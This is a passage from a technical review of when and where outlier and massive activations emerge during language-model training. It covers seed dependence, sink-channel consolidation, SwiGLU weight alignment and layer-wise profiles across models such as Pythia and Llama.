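| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 8% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 29% | 31% |
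| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 29% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 34 | 11 | 32% | 31% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 41% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 50% |

Some channels last from early on. Of the 38 outliers at step 4,000, 11 were also among the final 36, whereas chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.3 in a stream of 5,120 channels. But most of the early outliers were temporary. At step 5,000, 30 of the 42 outliers were not in the final set. The number of these temporary outliers fell to 13 at step 16,000 and 3 at step 64,000, which explains the fall in the total count during this period. Nrusimha and colleagues also found many outliers early in training and fewer later in their one-billion-parameter model, though their counts do not show which channels remained.

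Nearly all the channels that were outliers at step 64,000 remained outliers, but 18 of the final 36 were not outliers at that step. A new channel can therefore join late in training, long after the top three in Pythia-410M have settled.

Part of the contrast may come from how the two studies select channels. A channel just above the cut-off can drop out of a set of 36 after a small change in magnitude, whereas one that is far larger than the others will keep its rank through much bigger changes. The measurements also differ, since the Pythia-410M ranks concern only the sink token, while the Pythia-12B counts concern channels that are large for most inputs. Tracking the three largest last-layer channels would show whether they settle as early as the sink channels.

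Outliers were more stable in BERT-base. The two that Puccetti and colleagues studied stayed in the same channels over 2 million training steps, though their importance changed. After about a million steps, the model's accuracy without channel 218 slowly began to recover, so a channel can remain an outlier while the model comes to depend on it less.

### Each run settles on different channels

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, typically the initial weights and the order of the data. If the architecture favoured particular channels, models with different seeds would have the same outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares the three largest sink channels in five runs:

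| Model | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 357, 130, 966 | 110, 345, 27 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 207, 399, 308 | 263, 114, 399 | None |

No two of the three Pythia runs have a channel in common. If each had picked three of its 1,024 channels at random, this would happen about 97% of the time. The two small models share channel 399, and the chance of any match between them, with 512 channels each, is about 2%. But across all four pairs of runs, the chance of at least one match is about 4%, so this could be a coincidence. The position of the sink token, the layer where the massive activation first appears and the number of sink channels (one to three) also varied between seeds.

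BERT models vary in the same way, though these comparisons control less for other differences between the runs. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published BERT-base models with the same configuration had outliers in different channels, with opposite signs. The published BERT-medium has outliers in channels 400 and 427, their own BERT-medium has one in channel 417, and the BERT-medium that Puccetti and colleagues trained has outliers in channels 281 and 378.

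In theory, every channel starts with an equal chance of becoming the largest. Suppose we renumber the channels of the residual stream before training and move their initial weights with them. Adam updates each weight using only that weight's own gradients, so every weight would go through the same changes under its new number. The finished model would be a renumbered copy of the original, and its outliers would have moved to the new numbers too. The initial weights are normally drawn at random from the same distribution for every channel, so the renumbered starting point was as likely as the original.

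This argument does not work for rotations in general, because a rotation mixes the weights of different channels, and Adam would then rescale the mixed gradients differently. Adam can therefore favour the coordinate axes over other directions without favouring any one axis over the rest. In this sense the residual stream can have a privileged basis even though chance decides which channels become outliers during training.

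Channel numbers therefore don't carry over from one training run to another. An interpretability researcher who learns what channel 357 does in one Pythia-410M run has no reason to look at channel 357 in another, and would have to find its counterpart by its function. Engineers also have to make a separate list of outlier channels for each model they quantise.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* suggests that if engineers suppress individual channels, the sink will form again on different ones, "as the seed experiments confirm". But those experiments only show that runs with different seeds develop massive activations in different channels, which doesn't establish that a model would switch channels later in training. When the researchers set the relevant weights to zero and resumed training, the activation grew back in the same channel. They did not test what happens if a channel stays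 blocked.

### A few channels come to dominate the sink token

The top three channels of Pythia-410M were in place by step 4,000. Their share of the sink token's squared norm (the sum of its squared activations) rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% by the end of training, leaving 1% for the other 1,021 channels. The paper calls this process consolidation.

The top three channels gained about 2.9 times as much magnitude as the others lost, so the magnitude did not simply move from one group to the other. If that figure refers to squared magnitudes, then between step 16,000 and the end of training the top three grew by a factor of about 1.8 and the rest shrank by a factor of about five. Most of the change in relative size would then come from the decline of the other channels, which did not all shrink at the same time.

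Consolidation also explains why isolation, the size of the gap below the leading channels, reached about 17 in this model long after the max-to-median ratio had settled. In a hypothetical layer of 1,024 channels, the top three have magnitudes of 400, 390 and 380, the next nine are at 200, and the rest are at 1. The top three hold 56% of the squared norm. If the nine middle channels fall to 20, that share rises to 99%, and the third channel goes from 1.9 to 19 times the size of the fourth. The max-to-median ratio stays at 400 because neither the largest channel nor the median changes.

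The 51-million-parameter model did not consolidate in this way. Its eight largest channels kept 78% to 89% of their peak magnitudes to the end of the run, with no clear gap between them and the rest. It trained on only 2 billion tokens, versus 300 billion for Pythia-410M, so training may have ended before consolidation could happen. Its smaller size could also be the reason, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Pythia-1.4B, like Pythia-410M, began with an isolation near 1, but the detailed measurements of consolidation come from a single run of Pythia-410M on a fixed passage of text.

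Dong and colleagues found that the gap between the largest and third-largest channels in their models narrowed late in training. They take this to mean that large values were spreading over more channels. But the gap could also narrow if the leading channels became more similar in size while all of them grew further from the rest, so comparing only the top three doesn't show whether large values were spreading to more channels or concentrating in a few.

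### The surviving channels can stand in for one another

To test what each channel contributes, the researchers set channels to zero throughout Pythia-410M at step 16,000. They then measured how much attention later tokens gave to the first token, averaged over all layers and attention heads.

| Channels removed | Fall in attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| Any one of the top three | 0.004–0.015 |
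| All of the top three | 0.08 |
| A random channel | Negligible |

Removing all three channels at once had about three times the effect of the separate removals added together. The channels are therefore partly redundant, and when one is missing, the other two can maintain most of the sink. This may be because softmax turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. If the first token's score is far above the others, a moderate drop in that score barely reduces its share, but a large drop reduces it substantially.

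This test used one sequence of 256 tokens and a checkpoint at which the top three channels held only 55% of the sink token's squared norm. By the end of training, the other channels held almost none of it, so removing one or all of the top three could have a quite different effect then.

Redundancy also makes it harder to judge a channel's importance. A researcher who removed channels 357, 130 and 966 one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered much, but removing them together shows that they matter as a group.

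### Why do some large channels collapse?

The three largest channels at step 4,000 were also the three largest at the end of training, so early size partly predicts which channels survive. It does not explain why the fourth channel collapsed and the third did not. The researchers tested several explanations, but none worked.

The first measure, G, is how strongly the optimiser pushes a channel's weights to grow relative to their current size. G was above the level needed to offset weight decay both in the ten largest channels at the end of training and in channels that had been in the top 40 at step 16,000 but later lost more than 80% of their magnitude. The two groups' values overlapped, and some of the ten largest even had a negative G on text from outside the training data.

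These measurements may not be precise enough to detect a small difference. The researchers estimated G from 200 short batches of Wikipedia text, rather than from the gradients the optimiser accumulated during training. G may also be the wrong quantity to measure. In the 51-million-parameter model, the massive activation declined while the weights that write to it were still growing. A collapsing channel's weights could likewise look normal while its activation disappears. Comparing weight size with activation size in both groups would test this.

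Collapsing channels had gradients similar in size to those of the survivors, so weaker gradients do not seem to explain the collapse. In repeated runs of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the number of surviving channels had almost no correlation with the total attention to the sink. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that a model needs no more channels once the sink attracts enough attention. Competition for a fixed total magnitude does not fit either, because the sink token's overall magnitude changed during training.

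## When do outliers appear in the hidden layer of SwiGLU blocks?

Most outlier onsets that have been dated in the residual stream fall within the first 10 billion tokens. The hidden layer of a SwiGLU block seems to reach its most extreme values much later. Fishman and colleagues saw them in a 7-billion-parameter model after about 200 billion tokens, and attribute the delay to a slow change in the block's weights. But rare spikes can exist in this layer after 5 billion tokens, so the onset date again depends on how outliers are measured.

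### Llama2-7B after 200 billion tokens

Fishman and colleagues trained a model with the Llama2-7B architecture and recorded the largest activation in each layer over 128 training iterations. At the start of training, the maxima were stable across iterations. After 200 billion tokens, they occasionally jumped to far higher values. These two snapshots don't show when the jumps began.

Changes in the weights show more precisely when the outliers emerge. Each hidden unit has a weight vector v in the linear branch and a weight vector w in the gate, and its output for an input x is (x·v) Swish(x·w). In one unit that produced spikes, the correlation between v and w started low and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens. Both vectors also grew longer. In another such unit, the correlation became strongly negative. The loss of the model trained in 8-bit arithmetic diverged after about 220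 billion tokens.

To locate the failure, the researchers kept the input to the down-projection in 16-bit arithmetic and left the other matrix products in 8-bit. The model then trained normally, which is good evidence that the hidden layer caused the divergence. The evidence that alignment caused the spikes is weaker because it comes from two units that they chose because they spiked, with no ordinary units for comparison.

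The point at which training diverges also depends on which parts of the model use 8-bit numbers. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, used them inside attention as well. Their Llama-style models with 390 million, 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters diverged after 0.7, 1.1 and 6.6 billion tokens, respectively. The point of divergence therefore doesn't show when outliers appeared in any one layer.

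If Fishman and colleagues used Llama 2's published batch size of 4 million tokens, training on 200 billion tokens took about 50,000 weight updates. Pythia-12B's last layer developed outlier channels after only 2,000 to 5,000 updates, so the hidden-layer spikes would have come later in updates as well as in tokens.

### Why would the two weight vectors align?

When the gate's input is large and positive, Swish(x·w) is almost equal to x·w, and the unit outputs about (x·v)(x·w). The vectors w and v then play the same role. Fishman and colleagues use this to argue that training pushes them towards the same or opposite directions.

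The theorem concerns a network trained to minimise its loss plus a weight penalty, (μ/2)(‖v‖² + ‖w‖²). It assumes that training has reached a stationary point, where no small change in the weights lowers this total to first order. It also assumes that every gate is saturated, meaning that σ(x·w), the sigmoid factor in Swish, is almost exactly 0 or 1 for every token.

Write the unit's output as (x·v)(x·w)σ(x·w). Its derivative with respect to v is x(x·w)σ. Its derivative with respect to w is x(x·v)σ plus a term containing the slope of σ, which vanishes when the gate is saturated. Setting the derivatives of the total to zero gives

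v = Aw and w = Av, where A = Σₙ λₙ xₙxₙᵀ.

The sum is over tokens, and λₙ is −σ(xₙ·w)/μ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output at token n. Substituting one equation into the other gives v = A²v. Fishman and colleagues conclude from this that v and w are eigenvectors of A with eigenvalue 1 or −1, which would mean that w = v or w = −v.

That last step doesn't follow. The equation v = A²v also holds when v = a + b, where A leaves a unchanged and reverses b. Then w = a − b. The vectors v and w must have equal length, but the angle between them can be anything.

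For example, suppose a unit has to output 100 for the input (10, 0) and −100 for the input (0, 10). The perpendicular vectors v = (1, −1) and w = (1, 1) produce these outputs, with the gate open for both inputs. No smaller weights would give the same outputs, so the penalty doesn't push the vectors together.

The conclusion does hold for a unit that responds to only one kind of token. If every input that opens the gate points in nearly the same direction, A acts along that direction alone, so v and w must both lie along it. Suppose the unit only has to output 100 for the input (10, 0). The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −2) would work, as would two copies of (1, 0), but the two copies incur a smaller penalty because their combined squared length is 2 rather than 15.

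Real spikes seem to fit this special case. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2024) found that hidden-layer spikes occur at only a couple of tokens in a text, such as the start marker and the first line break. The theorem therefore plausibly explains the units that spike, but not hidden units in general.

The saturation assumption restricts it in a similar way. The neglected term is about 0.05% of the remaining term at a gate input of 10, but 27% at an input of 1. Apart from its learned scales, RMSNorm fixes the length of x, so a gate input can become large only if w grows or x aligns with w. For an ordinary unit, many tokens will produce gate inputs near zero, where the approximation fails.

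The theorem also describes where training ends, not how long it takes. With Llama 2's published learning rate of 0.0003 and decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay takes about 33,000 steps, or 130 billion tokens, to shrink an unused part of a weight vector to 37% of its size. This is consistent with alignment between 125 and 210 billion tokens, but it's only a rough estimate, because gradients also change the weights.

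### How much can alignment add?

If x has length L and the angle between v and w is θ, the largest output the unit can produce with an open gate is about

L² ‖v‖ ‖w‖ (1 + |cos θ|) / 2.

Fully aligning two perpendicular vectors therefore only doubles the maximum, while doubling the length of both quadruples it. Most of the rise from stable maxima to extreme spikes must have come from longer weights, larger learned scales or inputs that pointed more directly along the weights. Fishman and colleagues report that the vectors grew as they aligned, and this growth may matter more than the alignment.

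Alignment has a stronger effect on how often large outputs occur. When v and w are equal, any token that gives the gate an input of 10 also gives the linear branch a value of 10, but when they are perpendicular, the linear branch's value could be almost anything.

Dong and colleagues measured alignment in two models that they trained in 4-bit arithmetic. They computed the absolute cosine similarity between v and w for every hidden unit, then averaged it over each layer. The average rose steadily throughout training, without a sudden jump like the one in Llama2-7B, and was higher in the Qwen model than in the one with gated linear attention. The two results are compatible, because an average over thousands of units can rise smoothly even if each unit aligns abruptly at its own time. The average also can't show whether the units that aligned were the ones that spiked.

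Hernández-Cano and colleagues question whether quadratic growth and alignment fully explain the late divergence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 420 billion tokens with xIELU, an ungated activation function that also grows quadratically for large inputs. An xIELU unit has only one input weight vector, so it behaves somewhat like a SwiGLU unit whose two input weight vectors are already aligned. Training stayed smooth, and kurtosis remained orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style model.

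Quadratic growth is evidently not enough to produce extreme outliers. But the model also normalised the output of each block instead of its input, and it was much smaller than Llama2-7B. The experiment therefore can't show whether SwiGLU would also have avoided extreme outliers in the same design.

### Rare spikes after 5 billion tokens

Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, provides evidence from much earlier in training. Liu trained SwiGLU models with 300 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, in 5,000 steps, then computed the excess kurtosis of each channel's activations over 1.5 million tokens of new text. The highest value in each layer, averaged over layers, was 1,921 at the input to the down-projection and 35.9 at the input to attention.

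This version of kurtosis compares a channel's value at one token with its values at other tokens, so it is high for a channel that is usually near zero but occasionally spikes, and low for one that is always large. If a channel is near zero except for one spike every 2,048 tokens, its excess kurtosis is about 2,040. Liu trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the average of 1,921 would fit about one spike per sequence, perhaps at the first token, though other patterns could give the same average.

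Liu also tested whether these spikes depend on outliers in the residual stream. One model reserved 64 of its 1,024 residual channels as "depth registers", with separate normalisation and a penalty on values above 3. Kurtosis at the attention input fell from 35.9 to 2.85, close to that of a Gaussian, but at the down-projection input it fell only from 1,921 to 1,860. The hidden-layer spikes in this model therefore didn't require heavy tails in the block's input, although the evidence comes from one random seed.

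A SwiGLU block multiplies two branches, and their product can be much larger than either one. If neither branch exceeds 10, the product can still reach 100. How often this happens depends on whether the branches are large at the same tokens. If each branch reaches 10 at 1% of tokens, both do so at one token in 10,000 when their peaks are independent, and at one in 100 when their peaks always coincide. Weight alignment is one way to make the peaks coincide.

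Weight decay had little time to align the weight vectors here. With Liu's learning-rate schedule, it would have shrunk an unused part of a weight vector by only about 15% over the whole run. Either gradients aligned the vectors without much help from decay, or the spikes didn't depend on alignment.

These results don't contradict the 200-billion-token date, because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. A channel that spikes to 5 but otherwise stays near 0.01 has very high kurtosis, yet it would not disturb 8-bit training. The simplest reading is that rare spikes form early and become extreme later, but no published study has tracked both kurtosis and maximum size through one long training run.

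| Model | Sign of outliers | Tokens (billions) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, 300M | High kurtosis over tokens | Present by 5 | 5,000 |
| Fishman and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Weight correlation rises sharply in one unit | 125–210 | 31,000–52,000 (estimate) |
| Fishman and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Sporadic extreme maxima | Present by 200 | 50,000 (estimate) |
| Fishman and colleagues, Llama2-7B | 8-bit training diverges | 220 | 55,000 (estimate) |

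### Why did one study find no outlier channels here?

Nrusimha and colleagues examined the same site, the input to the down-projection, in Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and their own one-billion-parameter model. They found no outlier channels there, although all three models had them in the inputs to attention.

The results for two of the models don't really conflict, because their feed-forward blocks have no gate. Yang and colleagues recorded the largest input to each weight matrix in finished models, using 512 text samples. They found spikes at the down-projection in gated models such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, but not in the ungated models OPT, MPT, Pythia, Falcon and Phi-2. The ungated models still had very large values in the residual stream. OLMo-7B does use SwiGLU, so the lack of a gate can't explain its result.

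Short training may explain the result for the one-billion-parameter model, which saw only 50 billion tokens. This explanation is less convincing for OLMo-7B, whose full run lasted about 2.5 trillion tokens, unless Nrusimha and colleagues examined checkpoints from early in that run. Liu's results also show that a SwiGLU model can have rare spikes after far less training.

The OLMo-7B result is most likely due to how outliers were measured, because the six-times-average rule that Nrusimha and colleagues used can miss rare spikes. If a channel is typically at 1, like the rest of its layer, but spikes once every 2,048 tokens, the spike would have to exceed 10,000 for the channel to qualify as an outlier.

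An and colleagues count a hidden-layer activation as an outlier when it is 1,000 times the layer's average. One spike of that size every 2,048 tokens would raise a channel's average only from 1 to about 1.5 times the layer's average, so Nrusimha and colleagues would not count it as an outlier channel, even though its kurtosis over tokens would be about 2,000. Spikes may be even rarer in practice, because Yang and colleagues found that a token such as a line break triggers one only the first time it appears.

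OLMo-7B may therefore have hidden-layer spikes but no outlier channels, meaning channels with large activations over many tokens. Recording both the maximum and the average of every hidden channel across OLMo's checkpoints would test this inference directly.

### Replacing SwiGLU

If the product of two growing branches causes the extreme values, limiting the gate should reduce them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, replace Swish(z) for positive gate inputs z with

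z^(3/(√z + 1)) σ(z).

This factor never exceeds about 5.3, so for large inputs the unit's output grows no faster than its linear branch. The table shows the output when both branches receive the same input.

| Input to both branches | SwiGLU output | PowLU output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 53 |
| 20 | 400 | 103 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 351 |

Jiang and colleagues compared PowLU and SwiGLU in models with 7.9 billion parameters. After 400 billion training tokens, the input to the down-projection covered a narrower range with PowLU than with SwiGLU. In a much smaller model, the loss was only slightly higher with PowLU, at 1.912 compared with 1.910 for SwiGLU.

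In larger runs with SwiGLU in 8-bit arithmetic, sudden rises in the loss appeared mainly after 76,200 steps. A version that cut off large values delayed the problem to around step 77,000, and PowLU avoided it. The 16-bit SwiGLU run was stable too, so the gate's growth was a problem only at low precision. The PowLU and cut-off runs began as SwiGLU models and switched partway through training, so the comparison is imperfect. These runs also don't test alignment, because PowLU lowers large outputs whether or not v and w are aligned.

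Using a plain sigmoid as the gate, which can't exceed 1, also leads to much smaller outliers by the end of training, according to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that models trained with a gate that doesn't keep growing for large positive inputs come close to SwiGLU's performance. However, models already trained with SwiGLU are sensitive to having their large gate values suppressed. Models can evidently learn without these values, but come to use them when trained with SwiGLU.

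Capping hidden activations doesn't remove massive activations from the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* compares two 393-million-parameter models trained on the same 10 billion tokens from the same seed. One used smooth caps of 4 on the gate and 25 on the linear branch, so no hidden activation could exceed 100. The caps made the peaks smaller, but the model still developed spikes just before its full-attention layers and kept much of their magnitude between those layers.

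### The size of a hidden channel is partly arbitrary

Multiplying v by any positive number c multiplies the hidden unit's activation by c. Dividing the unit's row of the down-projection by c cancels this exactly, so the block computes the same function. A channel that peaks at 2,000 could just as well peak at 20, with output weights 100 times larger. (The gate vector w doesn't have this freedom, because doubling the input to Swish doesn't exactly double its output.)

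Fishman and colleagues use this symmetry in Smooth-SwiGLU, their fix for the divergence. At each step, they find the largest value in each hidden channel and use it to choose the channel's scale, s. They multiply the linear branch by s, convert the result to 8-bit numbers, and then divide by s. After training, they can merge the scales into the weights on either side, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

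With this change, and with the optimiser's running averages also in 8-bit, Llama2-7B trained past the point where it had diverged and performed about as well as the 16-bit version. Training was 34% faster than in 16-bit, compared with 27% faster when only the hidden layer's output stayed in 16-bit. The spikes therefore harmed 8-bit training because of their scale, which the symmetry does not constrain.

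Weight decay removes some of this freedom. Rescaling changes the combined squared length of v and the unit's output weights, which is smallest when the two have equal length, so weight decay should push them towards equal length over long training. The objective in the alignment theorem penalises v and w but not the output weights, so training could keep reducing the penalty by shrinking v and enlarging the output weights. Strictly, the objective's only stationary points have v = 0. Penalising the output weights as well, as ordinary weight decay does, fixes this and leaves the equations v = Aw and w = Av unchanged.

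The architecture already gives this layer a privileged basis, and a channel's size is weak evidence even of how strongly the model drives that unit, because a channel can be rescaled without changing the model's output. For example, multiplying one channel by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 would make it an outlier under the rule that Nrusimha and colleagues use, and could raise the layer's per-token kurtosis.

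Two other quantities don't depend on this choice of scale. One is the kurtosis of a single unit's activation over tokens, as Liu computed it, which measures how selectively the unit responds. The other is the unit's activation multiplied by the length of its output weights, which gives the size of its contribution to the residual stream. A unit with an activation of 100 and output weights of length 0.01 contributes as much as one with an activation of 1 and output weights of length 1.

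## In which layers do outliers sit, and does this change during training?

Published accounts place outliers in the middle layers, the last layer, the last four layers or the very first normalisation. Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different tensors and use different measures.

### How to make a layer profile

A layer profile is a list with one measurement for each layer. To make one, researchers choose a tensor, run the model on fixed text and compute the same measure in every layer. Repeating this at each checkpoint shows whether outliers move through the network during training. A standard layer offers five tensors to choose from:

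| Tensor | What it contains | Just after normalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running vector after the layer has added its updates | No |
| Attention input | The stream as the attention block reads it | Yes |
| Attention output | What attention has gathered from other tokens, before its final weight matrix | No |
| Feed-forward input | The stream as the feed-forward block reads it | Yes |
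| Down-projection input | The feed-forward block's hidden layer | No |

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measure the first of these, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* does too, with few exceptions. Nrusimha and colleagues recorded the other four in each layer of a 24-layer model, which gives 96 measurements per checkpoint.

A channel number refers to the same coordinate in every layer only in the residual stream and the two inputs that blocks take from it. Channel 600 of the stream is the same coordinate in layers 5 and 6 because each layer adds its output to the stream. Hidden units that share a number in different layers are unrelated, since each layer has its own weights.

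### Massive activations persist through the middle layers

In Pythia's residual stream, the max-to-median ratio is much higher in the middle layers than at either end. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the first one to three layers and the last one or two behave differently from the rest. In the 16-layer Pythia-1B, the ratio peaked early and then fell in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16, but rose until the end of training in layers 4 to 15, so high ratios became more concentrated in the middle. The pattern is clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters, though the relative depth at which it changes differs between Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B.

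The middle layers look alike because they mostly carry the same activation. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) removed the residual connections from a fully trained LLaMA-13B. The massive activation in layer 25 disappeared, while those in an early layer and in layer 39 remained. This test alone would be weak evidence, because removing these connections disrupts every later computation. However, in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found that without residual connections, massive activations still form in early layers but largely fail to spread.

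The last layers remove the activation by adding values of the opposite sign. Raman and colleagues list these values for five models. For each model, the table shows the channel with the largest early activation, always at the first token.

| Model | Channel | Early value | Values in the last one or two layers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 588 | −328 | +250 | −79 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 | −301 | +300 | −1 |
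| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | +415, +824 | +28 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −450 | +170, +277 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | +9,178, +2,688 | +2,809 |

The values almost cancel in three of the models. The remainder in Qwen2.5-7B suggests that other layers also write to its channel.

This explains why An and colleagues found spikes at the down-projection input of LLaMA2-7B in only a few shallow and deep layers. Each layer computes its own MLP hidden activations, so a spike there marks a layer that writes a large value to the residual stream, while the stream itself also has large values in layers that only carry them forward. The down-projection matrices with extreme weights are in the second layer and the last two, which is consistent with the early spikes creating the massive activation and the late ones cancelling it.

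The twelve climbing curves in Pythia-1B probably share nearly the same numerator, so they are not twelve independent observations of growth. The early peak in the last layer could mean that the final blocks learn to cancel the massive activation later than the early blocks learn to write it. Recording what the last block adds at each checkpoint would test this. Later cancellation would not explain the decline in the first three layers, where there may be nothing to cancel yet.

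### One layer, six tensors

Raman and colleagues also followed the largest activation through the second layer of LLaMA3.2-3B. These are its magnitudes at successive points in the feed-forward block:

| Point in the block | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before normalisation | 16.0 |
| Feed-forward input, after normalisation | 4.2 |
| Linear branch | 36.5 |
| Gate, after Swish | 13.7 |
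| Down-projection input | 499 |
| Output of the down-projection | 328 |

The value jumps to 499 because the two branches are multiplied, and 36.5 × 13.7 is about 500. When the researchers removed that one value, the largest output fell from 328 to 24. A profile of this layer's down-projection inputs would show one of the most extreme values in the network, even though its feed-forward inputs would look normal.

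### Outlier channels follow the stream, and many appear only at the end

Channels that are large on most tokens are distributed differently across layers. Nrusimha and colleagues found these outlier channels at all depths, mainly in the attention and feed-forward inputs. The main exception was the first layer, where many occurred in the attention output. The pattern by tensor type also held in Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B.

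Massive activations barely affect this profile, because normalisation caps them and they occur at too few tokens to raise a channel's average to six times the layer's average.

Under Macocco and colleagues' top-1% rule, the last layer had many more outlier channels than any earlier layer in six of eight models, all but Gemma-9B and OPT-13B. Most of the last layer's outlier channels first became outliers in layers near the end of the network.

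This result is compatible with the falling max-to-median ratio in Pythia's last layers, because the two concern activations of different sizes. When Macocco and colleagues applied the criterion that An and colleagues use for massive activations, they found none in the last layer of any model. The last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B average 9.8 standard deviations above the mean magnitude, which probably makes them tens of times larger than a typical activation. The largest massive activation in that model is 3,200 times the median. As the last block cancels a value of that size, the ratio can fall sharply even if dozens of smaller outlier channels appear.

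Part of the jump at the last layer may come from measuring a different tensor. Macocco and colleagues measured the last layer after the final normalisation. For every other layer, standard software for these models returns the residual stream before that normalisation, so the last count is not directly comparable with the earlier ones if they used this software for those. The normalisation does matter in Pythia-12B, where 16 of the 52 channels with unusual learned scales are outlier channels, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

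It can't be the whole explanation. The last down-projection also favours these channels. In its second-strongest output direction, 25 of the 43 largest entries belong to outlier channels. In Llama3-8B, the outliers match the down-projection but not the learned scales, yet the last layer still has many more of them than the layers before it.

### Why normalisation changes the profile

RMSNorm divides all of a token's channels by the same number, so only the learned scale on each channel, also called its gain, can change how they compare. The gain can create an outlier channel or hide one. Suppose that most channels have magnitude 1 and gain 1:

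| Channel | Magnitude in the stream | Gain | Relative magnitude after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A profile of the stream would count channel A as an outlier, and a profile of attention inputs would count channel B.

In several Llama models and GPT-2, Raman and colleagues found that outlier channels first appeared in large numbers at the normalisation before the first attention block. Multiplying by the gain added outlier channels, while dividing by the token's size added none. Replacing the outlier channels' gains with the average gain reduced the number of outlier channels.

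Their definition of an outlier channel may exaggerate the effect. The channel's mean must exceed the tensor's mean by four standard deviations, and the channel's own standard deviation must be below 1/3. The second condition depends on the overall scale. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.8 fails it, but if a gain of 0.3 shrinks every channel equally, that standard deviation falls to 0.24 and the channel passes. It stands out no more than before. The replacement test is better evidence because it changed only the gains of particular channels.

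Outlier channels also don't require a learned gain. Nrusimha and colleagues found them at the attention inputs of OLMo-7B, whose normalisation appears to have no learned gain, judging by Merrill's description of a later version. So the claim that outlier channels originate in the first normalisation can't hold for all models.

Even where the gain does create outliers, their size depends partly on where the gain is stored. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix removes channel B from the profile and restores channel A, without changing the model's predictions. Large gains still matter. In LLaMA3.2-3B, replacing all gains more than two standard deviations from the mean raised perplexity from 7.8 to 61.9, while replacing random gains raised it only to 8.0. The model's performance depends on amplifying those channels, but the weight matrix could amplify them equally well. The profile before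 normalisation is therefore more relevant to questions about a privileged basis in the residual stream.

### Do outliers gather in the last four layers?

Dong and colleagues give the most direct account of outliers moving during training. At the projection layers of their 4-bit models, large values appeared and disappeared in different layers between steps 400 and 2,100. By step 20,400, they had concentrated in the final layers, such as layers 20 to 23 of a 24-layer model. Dong and colleagues report that high kurtosis also tends to gather there, and recommend keeping the last four layers in higher precision.

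Part of this may be another effect of the gain, which they found to increase with depth in most models. If all the gains in a layer triple, its largest activation triples too. Kurtosis would stay the same because it doesn't depend on overall scale. The rise in kurtosis therefore needs another cause, such as gains that become more unequal. Within the feed-forward block, outliers were most common at the down-projection, where An and colleagues also found spikes in deep layers.

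The concentration in the last layers is compatible with the Pythia profile of massive activations, because most projection layers take a normalised stream as input, and normalisation limits the massive activations present throughout the middle layers. It is harder to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that the most extreme kurtosis in Pythia rarely occurs in the final layers. He and colleagues used channel-RMS kurtosis, while Dong and colleagues used pooled excess kurtosis, and their models differed in architecture and precision. Computing both measures on the same tensor of one model would show whether the formula accounts for the difference.

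The trend in size over training is also unclear. Dong and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the largest magnitudes stabilise or decrease, and in another that they increase monotonically. Their evidence supports a shift towards the last layers better than it supports either of these trends.

### What a single number for the whole model hides

The average kurtosis over layers can stay constant while the outliers move. For example, a 24-layer model could start with an excess kurtosis of 100 in every layer and end with 600 in the last four layers and 0 in the others. The average would be 100 both times.

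Averaging over layers can also hide opposite trends. In a 16-layer model, suppose the ratio rises from 500 to 2,000 in the twelve middle layers and falls from 300 to 100 in the other four. The average rises from 450 to 1,525, even though the ratio fell in a quarter of the layers. Taking the maximum over layers would hide the decline too, and would date the whole model's onset by the earliest layer.

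Counting rules that combine layers can exclude outliers at particular depths. Dettmers and colleagues count a channel only if it is large in at least 25% of layers, which is nine of the 36 layers in Pythia-12B. A channel that becomes large only in the last layer can't qualify, even if it is extreme for every token and removing it would change the model's predictions.

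## How do the optimiser and the architecture change the onset?

Nearly every onset dated so far was measured in a model with normalisation layers throughout, trained with Adam or a close variant. Checkpoints of such models can't show whether outliers come from language modelling itself or from the usual optimiser and architecture. To separate these causes, several groups changed one component at a time and compared kurtosis between runs. They used different versions of kurtosis, so their numbers are comparable only within a study.

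### Rotating the stream during training

Elhage and colleagues considered three operations that could make individual coordinates special: LayerNorm, floating-point rounding and Adam. They ruled out LayerNorm because their model with a single normalisation scale for all channels had activations at least as heavy-tailed as those with standard LayerNorm.

The rounding hypothesis was that a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates, because computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes. The test used two more models, with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the shared version, every block reads from the stream through the same rotation and writes back through its inverse. In the independent version, every read and every write has a different rotation. Each rotation is next to a full weight matrix that could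 undo it, so neither version restricts what the model can learn. Both models' losses differed slightly from the ordinary model's for about the first billion tokens, then matched it.

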